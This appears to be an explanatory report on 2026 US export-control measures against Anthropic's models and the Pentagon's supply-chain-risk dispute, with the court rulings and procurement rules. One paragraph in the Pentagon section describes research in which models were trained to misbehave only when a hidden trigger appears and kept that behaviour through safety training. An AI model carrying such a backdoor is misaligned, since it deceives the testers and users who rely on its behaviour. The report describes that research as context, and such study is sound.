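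The legal case also depends on each employee's access. It is strong for those who can copy or inspect the weights. An employee who only types questions into an internal tool sees no more of the model's technology than the customer in Paris does, so the objections to the broad reading apply to her too. Rozenshtein adds that, in practice, a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

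Officials also have to know that a model exists, and they knew about Fable because Anthropic had launched it. The June order invites developers to discuss unfinished models but doesn't require them to, and the summaries that large developers send to state agencies need not reach the Commerce Department.

### What legal basis remains

The AI Diffusion Rule had put the weights of some closed models in export control category 4E091. According to Morrison Foerster, the category formally stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 chip rule removed it, although Harvard Law Review treats it as gone since May 2025. In June 2026 the category was therefore still in the regulations, but the government had promised not to enforce it and used a letter instead.

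Even without the category, the Commerce Department can still send "is informed" letters, because they can cover items that are on no control list. It can also still impose interim controls on emerging technologies or write a new list category. It would have fairly strong legal grounds for stopping Anthropic from sending weights to a data centre abroad, but its power over ordinary online use remains as doubtful as it was in June, unless the Senate also passes the Remote Access Security Act and the president signs it.

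Sanctions law is another possibility. The Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia under emergency powers. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably count as such. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

None of these powers works well on a model whose weights are already public. Export rules generally exempt published technology and software, and the government cannot retrieve files that thousands of people have downloaded.

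The main loss from removing category 4E091 is predictability. Developers could compare a model with a listed category before spending money on a launch, but they learn about a letter only when it arrives.

### Is this licensing in practice?

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it began with partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. But it also said that government control over early access should not become permanent, according to RANE (2026).

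Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He made the full argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government sets a standard, influences who gets early access and decides when a company may launch. He wrote that none of these steps amounts to licensing by itself, but together they have the same effect. After what happened to Anthropic, developers will take any polite government request as a threat. Conner's think tank often opposes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is more sympathetic to the administration's technology policy, reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

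CNBC reported in July that officials had begun to dictate which organisations got early access to new models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied this, saying that the government doesn't approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The denial is legally accurate, since no statute requires a developer to obtain permission, but it is a less convincing account of what happened that summer. OpenAI changed its launch two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market, and it waited for clearance before expanding the release. But two cases don't show that every later release went the same way, and a company may have its own reasons to start with a small group.

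The framework might settle the question, but the government won't publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

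The office cited exemptions for classified information, for material that other statutes keep secret, and for privileged communications within the government. The government has a good case for hiding test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass the tests and an attacker could learn what the government fears. The exemption for privileged communications is harder to accept for a finished document that large AI companies have already seen. A judge can still order the document's release.

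Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a participating company can share a model with foreign governments. The last question could matter a lot to countries such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. On the first question, Tech Policy Press suggested that officials could compromise by keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or abilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

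### Speed without much review

The letter took effect within hours, while competition cases take years. The government didn't need Anthropic's agreement or proof that anyone had suffered a loss. If a model really did let strangers attack hospitals or power stations, a government would need to be able to act this quickly.

The same features make mistakes hard to correct. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it may prefer to negotiate. Anthropic's models were available again in under three weeks, well before a lawsuit would normally have ended.

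Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable and sued the US government on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion's contract entitled it to use the model but did not protect it against a government order to its supplier. The government withdrew the controls a week after the filing. Courts normally dismiss a case once the disputed measure has gone, unless the government is likely to repeat it, so they may never rule on whether the June letter was legal.

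The order was also a crude remedy for the problem that Sacks described. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate response. The government could, for instance, have given Anthropic 72 hours to block the jailbreak, or restricted only requests about hacking. Sacks would answer that the government had asked for a repair first. But the two sides had not agreed to accept any independent tester's finding.

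Anthropic doesn't object in principle to the government having the power to block models. Two days before the letter, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block models shown by such tests to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Conner also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn a restriction.

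### Licensing and concentration

In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to licensing itself in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They were responding to proposals to let only approved companies build the most advanced models, a stricter measure than anything the government did in 2026.

They argued first that it could not be enforced for long, because training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 42% a year. Falcon, then one of the best openly available language models, had used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest price they cited. Once hundreds of organisations can afford to train a model with a given ability, a government can't police them all without monitoring data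 centres very closely.

This objection has little force against the June order now, since Anthropic runs Fable on servers it controls and obeyed at once. It gets stronger over time, because a developer in another country could publish a model with the same hacking skills. If that happens a year later, the American restriction will have delayed access to those skills by a year. That may be long enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software, which is the purpose of the order's testing period.

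Their second argument was that licensing would concentrate the industry. Only a few companies could build leading models, and they would gain influence over the rules. Thousands of products would then depend on the same few models and share their security flaws.

The evidence that secret reviews favor large developers is mixed so far. The government's actions in June hurt two of the largest developers and briefly helped their competitors. But according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the big companies got to preview the secret framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. A company that has read the rules can prepare for a review while it is still training a model. A newcomer can't prepare this way, and a delay also hurts it more. For example, a start-up with eight months of cash would spend an eighth of it during a 30-day wait.

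Reviewers may also run short of time. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a three-month period in which companies released six models. If each review had taken 30 days, the government would have had an average of two models under review at a time. With the 90 days in the May draft, it would have had six. If a queue forms, a start-up without contacts in Washington will probably find it harder to get an early place. Published criteria and a fixed deadline would reduce that disadvantage, and a small developer whose model fell clearly below the threshold would know it could launch without asking.

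## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) in two courts. The dispute began over two bans in Anthropic's terms for military users, one on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and the other on using it for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted both bans removed, and it could pressure a supplier in ways that no private customer can.

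### From contract talks to a government-wide ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The two bans remained only as written terms, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

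For a long time the Pentagon did not treat the two bans as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept the two bans. Other developers also disagreed with the Pentagon in late 2025 about how it could use their systems, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

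On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This extended the demand on Anthropic to every company selling AI services to the Pentagon.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, he said, he would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

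The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

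The negotiations continued even then. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth relied on section 3252, a 2010 provision on the security of military computer systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

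Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She had already blocked the measures temporarily in March. Her main findings were:

- Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not doing that.
- Hegseth had no power to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded this.
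- The government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted.
- The Pentagon skipped required steps. Its rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract.

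The government also retreated from its main technical claim. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate.

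The government's technical argument was stronger than its evidence suggested. In 2024 Anthropic's own researchers trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss it. But any AI supplier could train a model this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. It therefore had to argue that it could not trust Anthropic in particular, and much of its evidence for that was Anthropic's public statements.

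### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In the Washington case, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion, which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined.

The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier's motive does not matter. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but found that it shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon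 cannot keep using an old version forever. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in restrictions had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked.

Lin had looked into one of those episodes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found an innocent explanation. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

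Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read all three as deliberate, deceptive subversion. She believed Congress did not intend the act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking the label.

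The majority's definitions cover even an ordinary software licence. If a company sells the Pentagon a database for 500 users and the program blocks the 501st, then under those definitions the company has controlled its product so as to decline to allow a use. Hegseth would still have to find a significant risk to national security, but courts give him broad discretion on that question.

The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "adversary" into the 2010 law but "any person" into the 2018 one, and a court should normally assume that Congress meant something by the difference. Henderson can reply that an American saboteur is also "any person", so the change widens who the law covers without turning an open contract dispute into sabotage. Her reading seems better, because under the majority's, a supplier could do very little to limit its product without posing a "risk".

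### How both rulings can stand

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
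| Chance to respond | Required beforehand | Enough afterwards, given the urgency |
| Result | Measures unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, so the two rulings are compatible. NASA may use Claude, and an aircraft maker may use it for civilian work but may not build it into a system for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling does not require any agency to buy from Anthropic.

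The two accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, because both courts examined the determination of 3 March and Michael's memo. The D.C. Circuit had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" in April, when it declined to suspend the exclusion, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The government most likely had both motives. A buyer that cannot get the terms it wants has an obvious reason to remove a product from its own systems, but that does not explain telling an aircraft maker to stop using Claude in its work for civilian customers.

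The courts also disagreed about notice. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit ruled, in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai, that the government must normally warn a company before labelling it a security risk. Lin relied on that decision. Five weeks later the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon's need to move quickly excused it from warning Anthropic first.

### What has happened since

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warned that the government could punish US companies for refusing Pentagon demands, as summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

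The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court will probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict over notice gives the full court a good reason to reconsider the ruling. A separate government appeal, against Lin's temporary order of March, had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

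Contractors cannot wait for the appeals to finish. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude for some customers and not others has to prove that none of it reaches the Pentagon's systems, and dropping Claude altogether may be cheaper. The lawful exclusion could therefore have some of the same effects as the boycott that Lin found unlawful.

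### Why Anthropic's terms did not hold

The Pentagon had agreed to the two bans, and Anthropic cared about them enough to risk a great deal of money. But Anthropic had no way to detect a breach. It also had no good remedy, because a contractor that sues the US government for breach can normally recover only money, and Anthropic would have lost little money from the surveillance of other people. The bans therefore depended on the Pentagon's need for Claude, which gave Anthropic leverage.

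A supplier's conditions last only while the buyer would rather accept them than switch. Suppose replacing Claude would cost $300 million in new software, testing and delay, and officials value freedom from the two bans at $50 million a year, or $250 million over five years. They would keep Claude. If a competitor's model then cut the cost of switching to $100 million, they would switch, even though Anthropic's terms had not changed.

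Hegseth made much the same point to Amodei in February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The government could also make refusal far more expensive than an ordinary customer could, because a private customer can withdraw its own business but usually cannot order a supplier's other customers to leave. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that maximum.

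Anthropic kept some leverage, however. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin treated the government's continued interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. That interest also suggests that officials will tolerate a difficult supplier if nobody else sells anything as good.

The AI companies might have kept the two bans if they had all insisted on them, since the Pentagon would have had no comparable American model to switch to. But competitors that agree to refuse a customer's terms risk breaking antitrust law, and each would gain by accepting the terms while the others held out. A law against the banned uses would avoid both problems, because it would apply whichever company supplied the model.

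### Federal rules for buying AI

Hegseth's January instruction is the central rule for the military. Two memos from the White House's Office of Management and Budget govern most civilian purchases. Under the first, from April 2025, agencies are to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid depending on one supplier, for example by making sure they can move their data. The second, from December 2025, requires contracts for large language models to include standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies must also obtain basic documents about each model, including its acceptable use policy.

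The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, went further in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would require suppliers to:

- let the government use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose", under a licence they cannot revoke
- make sure the AI does not refuse requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies
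- use only American AI systems
- disclose the AI systems they use to carry out the contract
- keep government data separate and not train models on it

The draft would thus add some restrictions and remove others in the same purchase. The ban on training protects the government's data, while the first two duties remove the supplier's control over how agencies use its model. Those two duties would also affect companies that never deal with GSA. A reseller that offers Claude to agencies would have to promise rights that only Anthropic can give, so it would have to get them from Anthropic or offer another model.

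The second duty could also cause safety problems if officials applied it literally. A model may refuse to give instructions for making a pathogen because its developer trained it to, though no statute requires that refusal. A government laboratory may have a good reason to ask for such instructions, but most federal employees do not, and a stolen login would give an outsider the same access. An agency could set its own limits for each group of users, provided it has staff who know which limits the model needs.

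Federal rules also provide less severe ways to drop a supplier. An agency can end a contract or buy from someone else. After giving a company notice and a chance to respond, it can also debar the company, which bars it from contracts and limits other contractors in hiring it. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Pentagon chose the rarely used 2018 act over the ordinary procurement channels. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship in the ordinary way, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

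### What the government could ask for instead

The same buying power could help with scraping, internal use and concentration, though not equally well.

An agency could require each bidder to state where its training data came from, whether it bypassed any barriers to collect it, and how it handled opt-outs. Under the False Claims Act, a bidder that knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who exposes the lie can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers. But the lie must have mattered to the decision to pay, and if the model works well, the government may have lost little. Agencies also have little reason to ask, since they want a capable model and the owner of the repair forum is not their customer.

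One exception is Clearview, whose main customers are federal agencies and the police. A ban on buying facial recognition built from scraped photographs would cost Clearview far more than its European fines, which it does not pay.

Disclosure of internal use looks more promising, because flaws in a developer's internal models can end up in the product the agency buys. A contract could require the developer to report, within three days, any case in which an internal agent disabled monitoring or broke into an outside system. That would cover incidents too small for the state laws, such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. Agencies already audit many contractors' accounts, so inspection would not be new. However, the reports would go to the buyer, and a Pentagon office might keep them secret.

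An agency could diversify its suppliers by, for example, capping any one developer's share of its AI spending at 40% and requiring software that works with several models. This would make it less dependent on each developer, but it would also make each developer's ethical limits easier to remove, because the agency could immediately switch to another. It would do little to reduce dependence on cloud companies, since three developers may all rent computing power from the same one. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Spread over two years, their combined maximum is $400 million a year, or about 0.05% of what the largest cloud companies are likely to invest in 2026.

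These conditions bind only companies that want federal contracts. If full disclosure of internal use would cost a developer $50 million a year, and its federal contracts brought in $20 million of profit, it would stop selling to the government and disclose nothing. A Chinese laboratory that distils Claude, or a start-up that keeps its best model to itself, has no federal contract to lose. Officials can also change the conditions without a vote in Congress, as Hegseth did when he ordered "any lawful use" terms.

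### Who should decide military uses?

The government's best argument is about accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funding, while Amodei is unelected. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the president and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backed the government in court, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses".

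That uncertainty could cause serious problems in practice. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. An officer facing incoming missiles may have only a few minutes to act. If ten suppliers each wrote their own rules, the officer would also need to know which supplier's model was running.

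Anthropic's argument starts from its knowledge of its product. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he maintained that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets alone. Anthropic's staff have probably seen more of Claude's failures than anyone else. The company's position is much like that of a helicopter engine maker that refuses to approve its engines above a certain altitude.

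His argument about surveillance is different because he worries that Claude might work too well. US agencies can buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst who reads 200 people's records a day would need more than 130 years to get through ten million, while enough copies of a model could do it in a day. Buying the records may be lawful either way, but Congress did not write the law with AI analysis in mind. Anthropic has identified a real gap, although a software company has no special authority to decide how much surveillance Americans should accept.

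Whether Anthropic's terms amount to a veto, as Hegseth claimed, depends on whether the Pentagon can buy a comparable model elsewhere. With several good models on sale, a refusal causes the Pentagon some delay and expense, but officials still make the decision. If one developer were far ahead, its refusal could stop a military programme, and the government's argument would be much stronger. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the 2018 act does not distinguish between these cases, so the Secretary can exclude a supplier he could easily have replaced.

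Both positions also rely on the word "lawful", and few laws cover these two uses. The Pentagon's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons, but a Secretary can rewrite that policy. The people whose records an agency might search have no contract with either side. Congress could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to search purchased records of Americans in bulk, and could write the rule on human judgement into law. Those limits would apply to every supplier's models, including OpenAI's, and to any the Pentagon built itself.
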